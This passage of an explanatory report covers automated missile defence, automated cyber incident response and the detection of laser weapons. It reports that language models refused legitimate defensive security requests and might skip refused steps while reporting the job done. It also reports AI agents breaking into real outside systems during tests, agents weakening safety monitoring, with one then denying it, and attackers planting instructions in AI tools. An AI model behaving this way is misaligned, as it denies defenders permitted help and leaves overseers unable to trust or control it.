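| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

By a rough calculation, giving interceptors 30 seconds less flight time against solid-fuel missiles means the defender needs about twice as many. An interceptor that accelerates at ten times the force of gravity to 4 kilometres per second covers about 400 kilometres in 120 seconds but only about 280 in 90, which halves the area it can reach. The study's fuller calculation gives 2.25 times as many interceptors.

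The study estimates the initial cost of 400 interceptors at $8 billion to $13 billion. At that rate, allowing 30 seconds for a human decision against ten Hwasong-18s would cost an additional $400 billion to $650 billion. Commercial launch prices have fallen a great deal since the estimates behind those figures were made, which could make the whole system ten or more times cheaper, according to the study. Even then, the 30 seconds would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. These figures are optimistic because they assume that every interceptor works, the attacker uses no countermeasures, and the defence doesn't try to protect Alaska or the northernmost cities.

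The defence would also have no chance to correct a miss. A 2003 study by the American Physical Society found that so little time remains after an interceptor launches that "the defense could fire only once", according to Physics Today's *APS study points to severe limits on boost phase missile defense*.

The American Physical Society mentions that better sensors and machine learning might estimate a missile's path sooner, though nobody has yet measured how much sooner. If they saved ten seconds, a person could use that time to decide without any loss of reach, so automating one decision would help keep another with people.

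In *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies*, Priedhorsky and Wells (2026), who both worked on the 2025 study, suggest launching the interceptor earlier. In their simulations, an interceptor can usefully launch as soon as the defence identifies a threat, before the missile's exact path is known. It can then adjust its course as estimates of that path improve. The interceptor would need a variable-thrust motor, and the defence would need reliable early detection, which they leave for later work.

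Launching an interceptor early means firing when the defender knows least about the target. In principle, though, a person could keep assessing the target during the interceptor's flight and order the interceptor to miss if the target turned out to be harmless, much as the Aegis crew in training destroyed its own missile in flight. Only the decision to fire would have to be quick, and the decision to hit could come perhaps a minute later. A mistaken launch would then waste an interceptor but not destroy somebody's space rocket. This would depend on a communication link to the interceptor, which an enemy would try hard to jam.

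### A setting that moves with the threat

*Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes Guetlein as saying on 14 September 2026 that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. He added that automation could take over a growing share of the work as an attack speeds up.

This is a sensible arrangement for interceptors on the ground, which often have minutes to spare. It suits interceptors in orbit much less well, because the system would still be on its peacetime setting when a surprise attack began. A fleet of 1,600 orbital interceptors would be enough to stop one Hwasong-18 if they could fire at once. If a person took 30 seconds to approve the shot, often none would be close enough. The Pentagon could buy the larger number needed to allow for the delay, accept gaps in coverage in peacetime, or leave the orbital interceptors on automatic all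 the time. Guetlein does not say in the quoted remarks which he would choose.

The programme has begun to test its command and control. In August 2026 Guetlein revealed the first large tests, including one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports two tests and quotes Guetlein's deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, as saying they were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, over the longest ranges the programme had yet tried. According to Defense Daily, Guetlein also told reporters that one test he couldn't describe had hit its target precisely. These reports give some evidence that the connections work but none about the changeable setting, because neither general described who approved the shots or whether the level of automation changed during a test.

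Gibson promised bigger tests over the following year if the money arrived. The orbital interceptors are due to fly in 2027 (Jamison, 2026, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*). In November, however, a Senate committee's draft bill cut deeply into the programme's $17 billion request for that year (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the same week that work was continuing on money already committed (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

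### Who moves the setting?

Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and accept that no human chain of command could act on thousands of tracks in time. They object that Guetlein described a slider without saying who moves it or who decides that the threat has accelerated. They also ask which engagements the system would then take on by itself, which it would refuse, and what would happen if an enemy learned what moves the slider.

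An enemy that knew the threshold could fire cheap rockets to push the system into automatic mode and make it waste interceptors. Or it could stay quiet until the moment of attack, so that the system was still waiting for people to decide. A fixed threshold is easier to exploit in these ways than an officer's discretion, but discretion takes time and different officers will use it differently.

Two failures against drones show that detection alone isn't enough. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley, an air base in Virginia, on 17 nights in a row. The base detected them but couldn't determine their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act. In January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, while a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the attack killed three soldiers. Faster software wouldn't have given anyone at Langley the authority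 to act, but better identification might have saved lives at Tower 22.

They also complain that the government has bought sensors and interceptors but not the rules that connect them. This seems somewhat overstated, since the programme has made command and control a priority and has nine companies working on it. But a company can build software that carries out any rule before anyone has decided what the rule should be, so the complaint about authority still holds.

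### Israel's automatic warnings

Gopalaswamy and Dant want people to write and rehearse the rules in advance. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, the military body that warns civilians of incoming missiles. A radar detection there can trigger a public warning within seconds, without human involvement, because people have already written the rules and practised them against thousands of real launches.

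The model suits public warnings better than interceptions in orbit. A false warning sends people into shelters for a while, and although too many would teach people to ignore the next one, each mistake is small and reversible. A mistaken interception in orbit might destroy another country's rocket, and China or Russia could take that for an attack. Israel has also had a great deal of practice with real missiles, while Golden Dome's rules for intercontinental attacks would have to rely almost entirely on simulations, which include only what their designers thought of.

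So the Israeli example is a strong argument for automating warnings and for letting computers point radars and alert crews without approval. It is a weaker argument for automatic firing, where it mainly supports rules set in peacetime that authorise the machine to fire within fixed limits. Crews would practise with these rules until they found out where they go wrong. For Golden Dome, the rules might specify the launch areas covered, the number of interceptors the machine may use, the officer who can switch on automatic firing, and when the authorisation expires unless that officer renews it.

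### Decision support or fully automatic?

Companies working on missile defence disagree about how much to automate. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) presents AI as a decision-support tool that sorts data so operators can concentrate on the situation, and calls the human touch "fundamental to mission success". Patrick Biltgen of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton told SpaceNews that "the human is the weak point in the loop". He thought a "full auto mode" might be necessary in some scenarios, provided engineers had properly verified it.

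His colleague Dan Wald took a position between these. In Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025), he described moving the human from in the loop to on the loop for fire control. Software would recommend intercepts, and the number of people needed would fall from a dozen to two. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, went further than any of them. *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025) reports her view that defence against hypersonic salvos and massed attacks needs command and control that makes decisions without human input.

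Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen are both developing interceptor prototypes for the Space Force, so neither is neutral. I think most of the disagreement comes from people talking about different decisions.

Lockheed Martin's examples are sorting sensor data and predicting when satellite parts will fail, neither of which involves firing a weapon. Porter is concerned about an attack too large for people to handle shot by shot.

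In a massed attack, each missile may need its own interceptor assignment, but a commander could authorise the defence once to fire at everything on a path towards the United States and let computers choose and time the shots. If the warheads coast for 20 minutes or more, the commander has time to give this permission after the launch and to withdraw it if the warning turns out to be wrong. Porter's argument therefore supports automating assignment and timing in large attacks, but it supports automating permission mainly for interceptors in orbit, which a commander would have to authorise before the enemy launched anything.

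According to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), the US Army planned to start by defining what human operators do at every terminal in a fire-control centre or launching station, and then what data those tasks need. Working task by task is slower than automating a whole post at once, but one operator's job can include both a routine calculation and the last check before a launch.

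Which decisions machines make may also have to depend on location. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that American forces overseas could later use the software. Crews there may have less warning and more allied aircraft and airliners nearby, so a rule that is safe for missiles rising from a known launch site could be dangerous around a busy airport.

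## Can automated cyber defence outpace intruders without causing its own outages?

A network defender can disconnect a computer with one command that takes effect in about a second, whereas a missile crew has to wait for an interceptor to arrive. Most of the defender's time is spent detecting a possible intrusion and confirming that it is real. Confirmation is necessary because disconnecting the wrong machine can stop a hospital or a payroll as thoroughly as an attack would.

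### An intrusion step by step

Many criminal intrusions now involve two groups. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, describes a first group that infects many computers through low-effort tricks such as malicious advertisements and fake browser updates. This group passes the access to a second group, which steals the victim's data or encrypts it and demands a ransom.

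Suppose an employee installs a fake browser update that opens a hidden connection, letting an outsider control the laptop. Someone from the second group connects, collects the passwords stored there and finds an administrator's. The intruder uses it to move to another computer, then to the servers that manage user accounts and hold the backups. Mandiant found that ransomware groups now systematically target backups so that the victim has to pay or rebuild.

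An automated defence could stop the supposed update as soon as it starts a program no update needs, and cut off all the laptop's connections except the one to the security team. It can also log the employee out everywhere and require a new password, in case the intruder already has the old one. This can take seconds, whereas an analyst who has to read the alert and phone the employee might need half an hour.

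Acting early also keeps the response small. A defender who acts at the start loses the use of one laptop for an hour. Once the intruder has an administrator's password, containment may mean shutting down servers and resetting hundreds of accounts.

### 22 seconds, 29 minutes and 14 days

Three figures for 2025 give very different impressions of how much time defenders have.

Mandiant measured how long intruders took to hand their access to a second group after breaking in. The median was 22 seconds, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. The first group used to advertise its access on criminal forums, but now it often installs the second group's tools during the original infection. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) notes that the process is automated in many cases. The 22 seconds is not a deadline for defenders, because the second group can use the access whenever it likes. But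 a minor-looking infection may already contain everything needed for a major attack, so Mandiant advises defenders to remove it before an attacker starts working through it by hand.

Breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to others, is closer to a real deadline. CrowdStrike (2026) reported an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions and 27 seconds for the fastest. It described the average as 65 percent faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one case, the intruder began copying data out within four minutes. CrowdStrike sells software that responds to such attacks, so it has good access to the data but also an interest in reporting alarming figures.

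In Mandiant's investigations, attackers were inside a network for a median of 14 days before being noticed. This dwell time was far shorter than the 146 days in 2015 but slightly longer than the 11 days in 2024. The median for espionage was 122 days. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that spies install on network equipment that can't run ordinary monitoring software, lasted 393 days on average.

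### When does a faster response help?

The table compares a response that takes an hour with one that takes a minute. The alert times in the first three rows are invented, and the rest come from CrowdStrike and Mandiant.

| Intrusion | First alert | Intruder spreads or steals | Contained with a one-hour response | Contained with a one-minute response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average criminal breakout | 2 min | 29 min | 62 min, too late | 3 min, in time |
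| Quick data theft | 2 min | 4 min | 62 min, too late | 3 min, in time |
| Fastest breakout | 10 s | 27 s | 60 min, too late | 70 s, too late |
| Median intruder dwell time | 14 days | Probably long before the alert | 14 days and 1 hour | 14 days and 1 minute |

In the last row, responding 60 times as fast shortens the intruder's stay by 0.3 percent. A spy who has been reading email for two weeks has already seen most of it. In that case, money would do more good if it were spent on monitoring equipment that is currently unmonitored, or on keeping activity logs for longer than the usual 90 days.

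A faster response is decisive when the alert comes early and the damage follows within minutes, as with ransomware, quick data theft by criminals, and self-spreading malware. It can also help at the end of a long intrusion. If a gang has been inside a network for ten days and then starts encrypting files, software that isolates the first affected server within seconds may save the others, although it can't recover data the gang has already copied.

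Even for ransomware, though, a quick response depends on detecting the intrusion. In 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers, presumably through the ransom demand. Automated containment would not have helped those victims unless their systems had raised an earlier alert that nobody acted on. Some probably had, since Mandiant advises organisations to stop ignoring minor malware alerts.

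These figures also leave out most successful defences. A company whose software isolates an infected laptop in the first minute rarely needs to hire Mandiant, so the 14-day median describes intrusions in which the early defences failed. Automated containment could be stopping a large share of attacks without changing the median.

### A learning agent on a test network

How well an automated defender chooses its own actions is separate from how fast it acts. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, September 2026) reports a test on a network of 37 virtual machines. The network ran on the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range, a closed system for exercises. An automated attacker called Lore tried to spread through the network for two hours at a time. In some runs, simulated employees also sent emails, opened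 files and logged in to other machines.

Every 30 seconds the defender received any new alerts and could take one action. It could shut a machine down, or block the machine's traffic to other parts of the network. The researchers scored each run by adding up, at every step,

cost = Σ (*C* + *I*) over machines the attacker controlled + Σ *A* over machines the defender had shut down

where *C*, *I* and *A* are ratings from 1 to 5 for how much each machine's confidentiality, integrity and availability matter. Blocking a machine's traffic cost half of *A*.

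An ordinary office computer had *C* = 2, *I* = 5 and *A* = 5, so the defender lost 7 points a step by leaving it to the attacker, 5 by shutting it down and 2.5 by blocking it. Assuming that blocking kept the attacker out completely, it was worthwhile only if the chance of the attacker otherwise taking the machine was above 2.5/7, or about 36 percent. For shutting it down, the threshold was about 71 percent. A defender who reacted to every alert would do badly unless most alerts were real.

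The researchers compared four automated policies over 134 runs. One did nothing, and another, written by hand, disabled any machine that had an alert. The third learned by trial and error in a simulator, and the fourth was a version of it trained with alerts that were wrong 1 percent of the time. Five people with experience in reading activity logs also did the task once each. The table gives the average total cost with simulated employees present, with the part that came from the defender's own actions in brackets.

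| Defender | Attacker that explored widely | Attacker that took a direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 10,875 (0) | 2,883 (0) |
| Hand-written policy | 12,157 (10,107) | 9,525 (8,046) |
| Learning agent | 14,270 (12,456) | 13,205 (11,770) |
| Learning agent trained with false alerts | 8,597 (5,565) | 5,812 (4,157) |
| People | 2,875 (1,069) | 2,956 (815) |

The agent trained with false alerts clearly beat the hand-written policy, the result Nyberg and colleagues emphasise. But the plain learning agent did worse than the hand-written policy, and both did worse than no defence at all, even though they were good at stopping the attacker. Against the attacker that explored widely, the plain learning agent prevented 83 percent of the damage, but it disabled so many machines that the outages did more harm than the attack would have done.

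The people won because they left healthy machines alone. Against the direct attacker, they let through more damage than any of the three active agents but caused only a fifth as much disruption as the best of them. They still did no better than doing nothing, because this attacker targeted few valuable machines.

Ordinary work confused the agents. With no attacker on the network, the researchers measured a false-alert rate of 1.7 percent per check for each type of attack step, which rose to 3.3 percent once the simulated employees were active. At the higher rate, each type of alert would appear falsely about eight times in a two-hour run. Against the direct attacker, adding employees roughly doubled the penalties of the hand-written policy and the plain learning agent, and raised those of the better agent by 80 percent. The better agent had trained with a third as many errors as it then met,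 so training with a more realistic rate might well improve it.

The ranking of defenders depends on how much an organisation minds an outage, so a bank protecting its payment system and a defence ministry protecting its archive could reasonably choose differently on the same evidence. Against the attacker that explored widely, the best agent would have remained worthwhile even if the attacker's damage had been given a quarter less weight. Against the direct attacker, it would have been worthwhile only if the damage had been given more than three times its original weight.

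The test was also easier for human defenders than real work is. Lore needed about two hours to reach its goals, so taking five minutes to think did little harm, and the five participants knew that an attack was under way. An analyst covering a night shift for twenty companies has neither advantage. A person would be too slow to stop a 27-second breakout, however good their judgement, and so would these agents, which received new alerts only every 30 seconds.

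Several mishaps during the research are as instructive as the scores. In an early version, blocking a machine also blocked its alerts, so the defender could not monitor the machines it had isolated. Simulated employees switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down. For several rounds, a fault left the attacker almost inactive, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it until they compared the results with those of a defender that did nothing. A company could make the same mistake if it has a year with few incidents after buying an automated defence.

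### Automated patching

Software can also repair the flaws that intruders use. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists searched 54 million lines of real software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together they found 54 (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent.

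The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. The trade publication CyberScoop reported that the systems patched 11 of the Java flaws but none of the C flaws. That gap mattered because most operating systems and the software in many industrial devices are written in C.

The contest ended in August 2025, and the tools have advanced since. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 more flaws in over 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, the team that came third, said AI could now do in hours an assessment that once took several people six months.

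A patch written in 45 minutes still comes too late to stop an intruder who breaks out in 29, and it then has to be installed. Operators of power plants and hospitals often run customised equipment on which they can't easily test a change, and some of it they can't patch at all. Nighswander's company had agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure, partly because others couldn't get permission or thought their own staff were enough.

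Fast patching can remove a flaw before anyone exploits it, but attackers are currently ahead. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that attackers use it, on average, a week before the patch comes out. Installing patches sooner can't close that gap by itself. Defenders would have to find flaws before attackers do, and the contest's systems look most useful for that task.

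### When the model refuses to help

A cyber defence system that runs on a language model may refuse defensive tasks. Developers train models to refuse requests that resemble hacking, and analysing malware or closing off routes of attack requires much the same vocabulary as attacking.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made while defending live systems in an American college competition. The three models studied refused 12.2 percent, counting vague answers as refusals. The refusal rate was 43.8 percent for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them), 34.3 percent for malware analysis and zero for reading logs. The models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as other requests.

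The models refused 21.8 percent of requests that included a claim of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), against 11.6 percent of requests without one. Some of that difference could come from students explaining themselves mainly when a request was delicate. But when the researchers removed the explanation from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent, so the wording seems to have had an effect. Attackers often pretend to be authorised, and the models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign.

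The models date from 2024, so the percentages probably don't describe the ones defenders use now. Campbell and colleagues worry most about autonomous agents, which they say can't rephrase a refused request as a student can. This seems too strong, since a designer can program an agent to try again or switch to another model. More convincingly, they also worry that an agent might skip a step the model refused and still report the job complete, so the security team would believe it had a protection that was never in place.

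### Proving software safe in advance

Prevention avoids the race altogether. If a program has no flaw for an intruder to exploit, it doesn't matter how quickly the intruder works.

Ordinary testing runs a program on many inputs and looks for failures. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input, and a computer checks each step of the proof. Formal verification used to be far too slow for everyday software. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system core, took 20 person-years.

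Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its Claude model, in a project with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties for 123 widely used open-source libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, explains that the proofs cover the compiled code that a computer runs, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the program correctly.

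EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved test programs using 239 particular entry points end normally, with no crash or memory error, for inputs under 64 megabytes. This is a narrower guarantee than showing that all 123 libraries are secure. The proofs also assume that mathematical models of Linux and RISC-V, a type of chip much less common in servers than x86, are accurate. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) described a similar proof for one complete Linux program on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V.

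A proof also doesn't show that somebody chose the right property to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easy to produce, the difficult part becomes stating what the program should do and modelling its surroundings. A library can pass every check for memory errors and still give the wrong user access to a file if nobody specified who may read it.

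*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the research company Galois, suggests that if AI can automate proofs about software, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw. However, attackers exploited software flaws in just 32 percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, and only some of those flaws will have been memory errors. In another 11 percent the intruder tricked an employee over the telephone, and in 9 percent the intruder used a stolen password. Proofs about software would not have stopped these, so organisations will still need some kind of fast response even if verification succeeds.

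### A false ransomware alarm

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, work through a case in which fast containment goes wrong. An automated defender detects that a vital server is renaming files in bulk, as ransomware does when it encrypts them. It isolates the server, ends all sessions and freezes the account that runs the server's software. But the files are being renamed because an administrator is moving data to a new system, with approval. The company's customers lose the service until somebody works out what happened and reverses the containment.

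In their example, the defender kept complete records, a person could have overridden it, and the reversal worked as rehearsed. The defender failed because nobody had given it information about the planned work. They recommend limiting it to advice when it lacks up-to-date information on scheduled changes, and requiring two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything vital.

Whether to isolate at once or wait for a person depends on two costs. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real, *D* the extra damage an attacker would do while a person checks, and *C* the cost of an unnecessary outage. Isolating immediately is better when

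*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

In an invented example, isolating an office laptop by mistake costs $100, while a real intruder on it would do $10,000 of damage while the alert is checked. Immediate isolation is then worthwhile if the alert has more than a 1 percent chance of being real. For the server that takes all the company's orders, a mistaken outage costs $100,000 and an intruder would do $300,000 of damage during the check, so the chance has to exceed 25 percent. An alert that is right one time in ten therefore justifies isolating the laptop but not the server.

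The required chance also depends on the time of day. If nobody would look at the server's alert until morning, the extra damage might be $5 million, and the required chance falls to 2 percent. So it can be sensible to let software isolate a server at night but not in the afternoon. The estimates of *p* are the weak point, because real attacks are so rare among alerts that people tend to overestimate it.

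Newer agents can also improve *p* without waiting for a person, by gathering evidence before they act. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that respond to a first warning by retrieving more logs and looking at related users and machines. An agent could check the calendar of planned work in a second or two and find the data transfer there, if the administrator had entered it.

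In Kang and colleagues' other example, the mistake is harder to undo. After maintenance, a server's clock is slightly wrong, and the six-digit login codes that depend on the time stop working. The automated defender mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack and cancels everybody's credentials, which could lock out the administrators who would have to reverse the decision. Kang and colleagues would require two people to approve that action, leaving the software with milder measures such as slowing down login attempts. Slowing down a suspected password attack gains nearly as much time as a lockout would.

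### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. The update itself caused the crashes, not a decision by an AI or a system mistaking something for an attack. Kang and colleagues make the same distinction.

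The update contained new rules for recognising attacks. According to CrowdStrike's investigation, it made the software read a 21st value from a list that held only 20, and because the software runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then millions of computers had installed it, and many crashed again each time they started, so technicians had to repair them by hand, which took several days in some places.

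Security software needs deep access to a computer to stop an intruder quickly, and its new rules have to reach every customer quickly because attackers change their methods. A faulty update gets the same access and spreads just as quickly, as the outage showed. If each customer had approved the update separately, far fewer machines would have crashed, but customers would also have waited longer for protection against new attacks.

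CrowdStrike afterwards adopted a compromise and now releases such updates in stages, so that a fault shows up on a small group of machines first. With an hour's delay between the first group and the rest, the 78 minutes would have been nearly enough to confine the damage. Learning about a new attack method an hour late matters little to most customers, because breakout times measure how fast an intruder moves inside one network, not how fast new methods spread around the world. Similarly, limiting how many machines an automated defender may isolate in ten minutes does little harm in a real intrusion that starts on one laptop, and it stops a mistaken rule from shutting down the whole company.

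The error, reading beyond the end of a list, is a kind of memory error that Claude's proofs rule out for its test programs. Security software would be a good candidate for such proofs, although a driver deep inside Windows is much harder to model than a library that reads image files.

### Provoking a defence

An attacker who knows how an automated defence reacts can trigger it deliberately to cause an outage. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anybody who knows the usernames can lock out the staff by entering wrong passwords. If a defence blocks the address an attack seems to come from, an attacker can fake the address of a supplier or customer to get them blocked. An intruder may only need to make a vital server look infected for the defence to take it offline.

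In Nyberg and colleagues' test, the attacker that explored widely kept trying to connect to office computers, even ones it had no means of taking over. Those attempts alone raised alerts, and the defenders responded by cutting the computers off, which disrupted the organisation's work. The attacker had not planned this, and one that had could presumably have caused more disruption with less effort.

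Automated defences that use language models have another weakness, because attackers could hide instructions in the file names, emails and log entries that the models read. CrowdStrike reported that in 2025 attackers had slipped malicious instructions into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations. Those tools weren't necessarily defensive, but a security agent that can isolate servers and cancel accounts would be a much more rewarding target.

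Exempting the most important machines from automatic action removes the easiest way to provoke an outage, but it also gives an intruder a safe place to hide once the list of exempt machines leaks. Requiring independent evidence before acting works better. An attacker can easily produce a burst of failed logins, but needs more access to also produce matching signs on the network and the server itself. An attacker with that much access is often a real intruder who should be cut off.

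### Hitting back automatically

Some defences could also attack the source of an intrusion. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), told *Wired* magazine about an NSA programme called MonsterMind. He said its software would scan internet traffic for the beginnings of a foreign cyberattack and block it, and could also counterattack with no person involved. The NSA has not publicly confirmed his account, so the programme's abilities, and whether it was ever used, remain uncertain.

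Snowden's objection was about attribution, or working out who is behind an attack. Attackers usually work through computers they have already broken into. He gave the example of somebody in China making an attack appear to come from Russia, so that the American response hits a Russian hospital.

The division of labour among criminals makes attribution harder still. In 30 percent of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, the intruders used access created by an earlier break-in. The traces at the point of entry may therefore lead to a different group from the one doing the damage. Investigators can take weeks to work out which group did what, and software that strikes back within seconds would have only the initial evidence.

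Containment, such as isolating an infected laptop, works equally well whoever the intruder is, and a mistake affects only the defender's systems. Striking back usually gains little extra time, because blocking the connection on the defender's own network stops the attack just as fast. The exception is an attack from too many machines to block, which disabling the computer that directs them might end. Police and courts can already have such computers seized or disconnected. This takes longer, and the attack continues in the meantime, but a court is less likely than an automated counterattack to shut down a hospital by mistake.

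### Agents that exceed their limits

In 2026 several AI developers reported that their agents had gone beyond what they were allowed to do during security work. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models that the tests were simulated, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

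That October, OpenAI described two cases of a different kind of overreach, according to ABC News. Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so.

Anthropic's cases happened during attack exercises, so they don't establish how often a defensive agent would do the same. But a defensive agent would need less effort to cause harm, because it already has administrator access to the network it protects and its instructions are often as broad as "stop the intrusion". If it traced an intruder's connection to a rented server and disabled that server, it would have carried out an automatic counter-attack that nobody had approved. Written instructions not to do so are a weak safeguard when the agent can misjudge where it is operating. It is safer to give it passwords and network connections that work only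 inside the organisation, so that it can't act on outside systems even if it mistakes them for its own.

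## Can anything react to an attack by laser or microwave?

A laser beam travels at the speed of light, so the earliest sign of the shot is the arrival of the beam itself. A defence therefore has at most the dwell time to react, meaning the seconds the beam must stay on one spot to do damage. A microwave pulse can end in less than a millionth of a second, which may leave no time to react.

Directed-energy weapons already exist. *Counter Directed Energy Weapons and the Defense of Naval Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Johnson, Ansley and colleagues, 2023) lists Chinese vehicle-mounted lasers of 30 to 100 kilowatts with ranges of 4 to 25 kilometres. Drones are the most exposed targets because they have thin skins and often fly close to the enemy.

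### How long does a target last?

A simple model divides the energy needed to melt through the target by the rate at which the target heats up:

dwell time = *E* / ((1 − *R*) × *P* − *L*)

*E* is the energy needed, *P* the laser power that arrives, *R* the share the surface reflects, and *L* the rate at which heat escapes.

For example, melting a patch of aluminium 10 centimetres square and 1 centimetre thick takes about 260 kilojoules. If 100 kilowatts arrive and the surface reflects 90 percent, the patch absorbs 10 kilowatts and melts in about 26 seconds, or somewhat longer once heat losses count. If the surface reflects 99 percent, the patch absorbs only 1 kilowatt. Heat may then escape as fast as it arrives, and the patch never melts. (Drone skins are much thinner than a centimetre, so real dwell times could be a good deal shorter.)

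The main public analysis of how to survive a laser weapon is by Johnson and colleagues, most of them at the US Naval Postgraduate School or naval aviation centres. They used a model of this kind to simulate a 100-kilowatt laser attacking four naval drones. They counted a drone as destroyed if the laser needed less than five seconds, and ran the swarm and evasion cases five times each.

| Drone | Dwell time needed, no defence | In cloud | With matching mirror coating | Survived in a swarm | Survived by evading |
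|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large patrol drone (aluminium) | 31.2 s | 72.7 s | No limit | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Large combat drone (composite) | 3.4 s | 4.6 s | No limit | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Helicopter drone (composite) | 3.2 s | 4.3 s | No limit | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Small surveillance drone (composite) | 3.0 s | 3.9 s | No limit | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

I think the patrol drone survived mainly because of its aluminium, although the study attributes its survival to its distance from the laser. In the model, the combat drone was about 27 times as far away as the small one, and this added less than half a second to the dwell time. The patrol drone was 8,200 nautical miles away, more than a third of the way around the Earth, where no beam from the ground could reach it. These distances match how far each drone can fly, not how close it gets to a laser. The dwell times are therefore more useful for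 comparing materials than for judging safe distances.

The results for swarms and evasion are even weaker. Johnson and colleagues had no data on how well either tactic works, so they assumed a 70 to 100 percent chance of success for swarms and 30 to 50 percent for evasion. The simulated drones then survived 14 times out of 20 when swarming and eight times out of 20 when evading, roughly the rates they had assumed.

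The results also depend on the five-second cut-off. Cloud lengthened the dwell time of the composite drones by about a third, but all three still counted as destroyed. With a four-second cut-off, two of them would have survived. A real laser would keep firing past five seconds if it could hold its aim on a slow drone.

### Detecting the beam

Many targets cannot detect that a laser is burning them. Johnson and colleagues write that naval equipment cannot detect such an attack while it is happening, so a crew might learn of it only when assessing the damage. In 2026, there was still no publicly known case of an armed force fielding a dedicated defence against laser weapons, according to Laser Wars' *How to Counter a Laser Weapon*.

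Some helicopters carry laser warning receivers, which detect the lasers that enemies use to measure distance or guide missiles. These receivers might detect an attacker that measures distance by laser before firing, but they would not detect one that aims with a camera.

These receivers are limited because the beam has to hit the detector. A weapon's beam may burn through a wing without touching a sensor on the nose. The sensor would then have to pick up the faint light that the air or the wing scatters. Matching the sensor to the laser's wavelength helps by cutting out daylight, but the defender has to know the wavelength beforehand.

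*Laser discrimination and detection at the sub-pW level* (Benton, Ellis and Li, 2025) describes a device that avoids that requirement. It splits incoming light between two paths of different length and recombines it. Laser light stays in step with itself over a longer distance than daylight does, so only laser light produces an interference pattern. The device detected red, green and blue lasers without adjustment, and picked up a red one at 0.38 trillionths of a watt.

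That faintest signal took four seconds to detect, longer than the three composite drones lasted without a defence. Light scattered from a weapon would probably be far stronger and take less time to detect. But the tests used visible light, and most laser weapons are infrared, so the device would need different detectors.

Another approach is to point a camera at the platform's own surface and look for the spot where the laser lands (Sandia National Laboratories, *Broad-area laser awareness sensor*).

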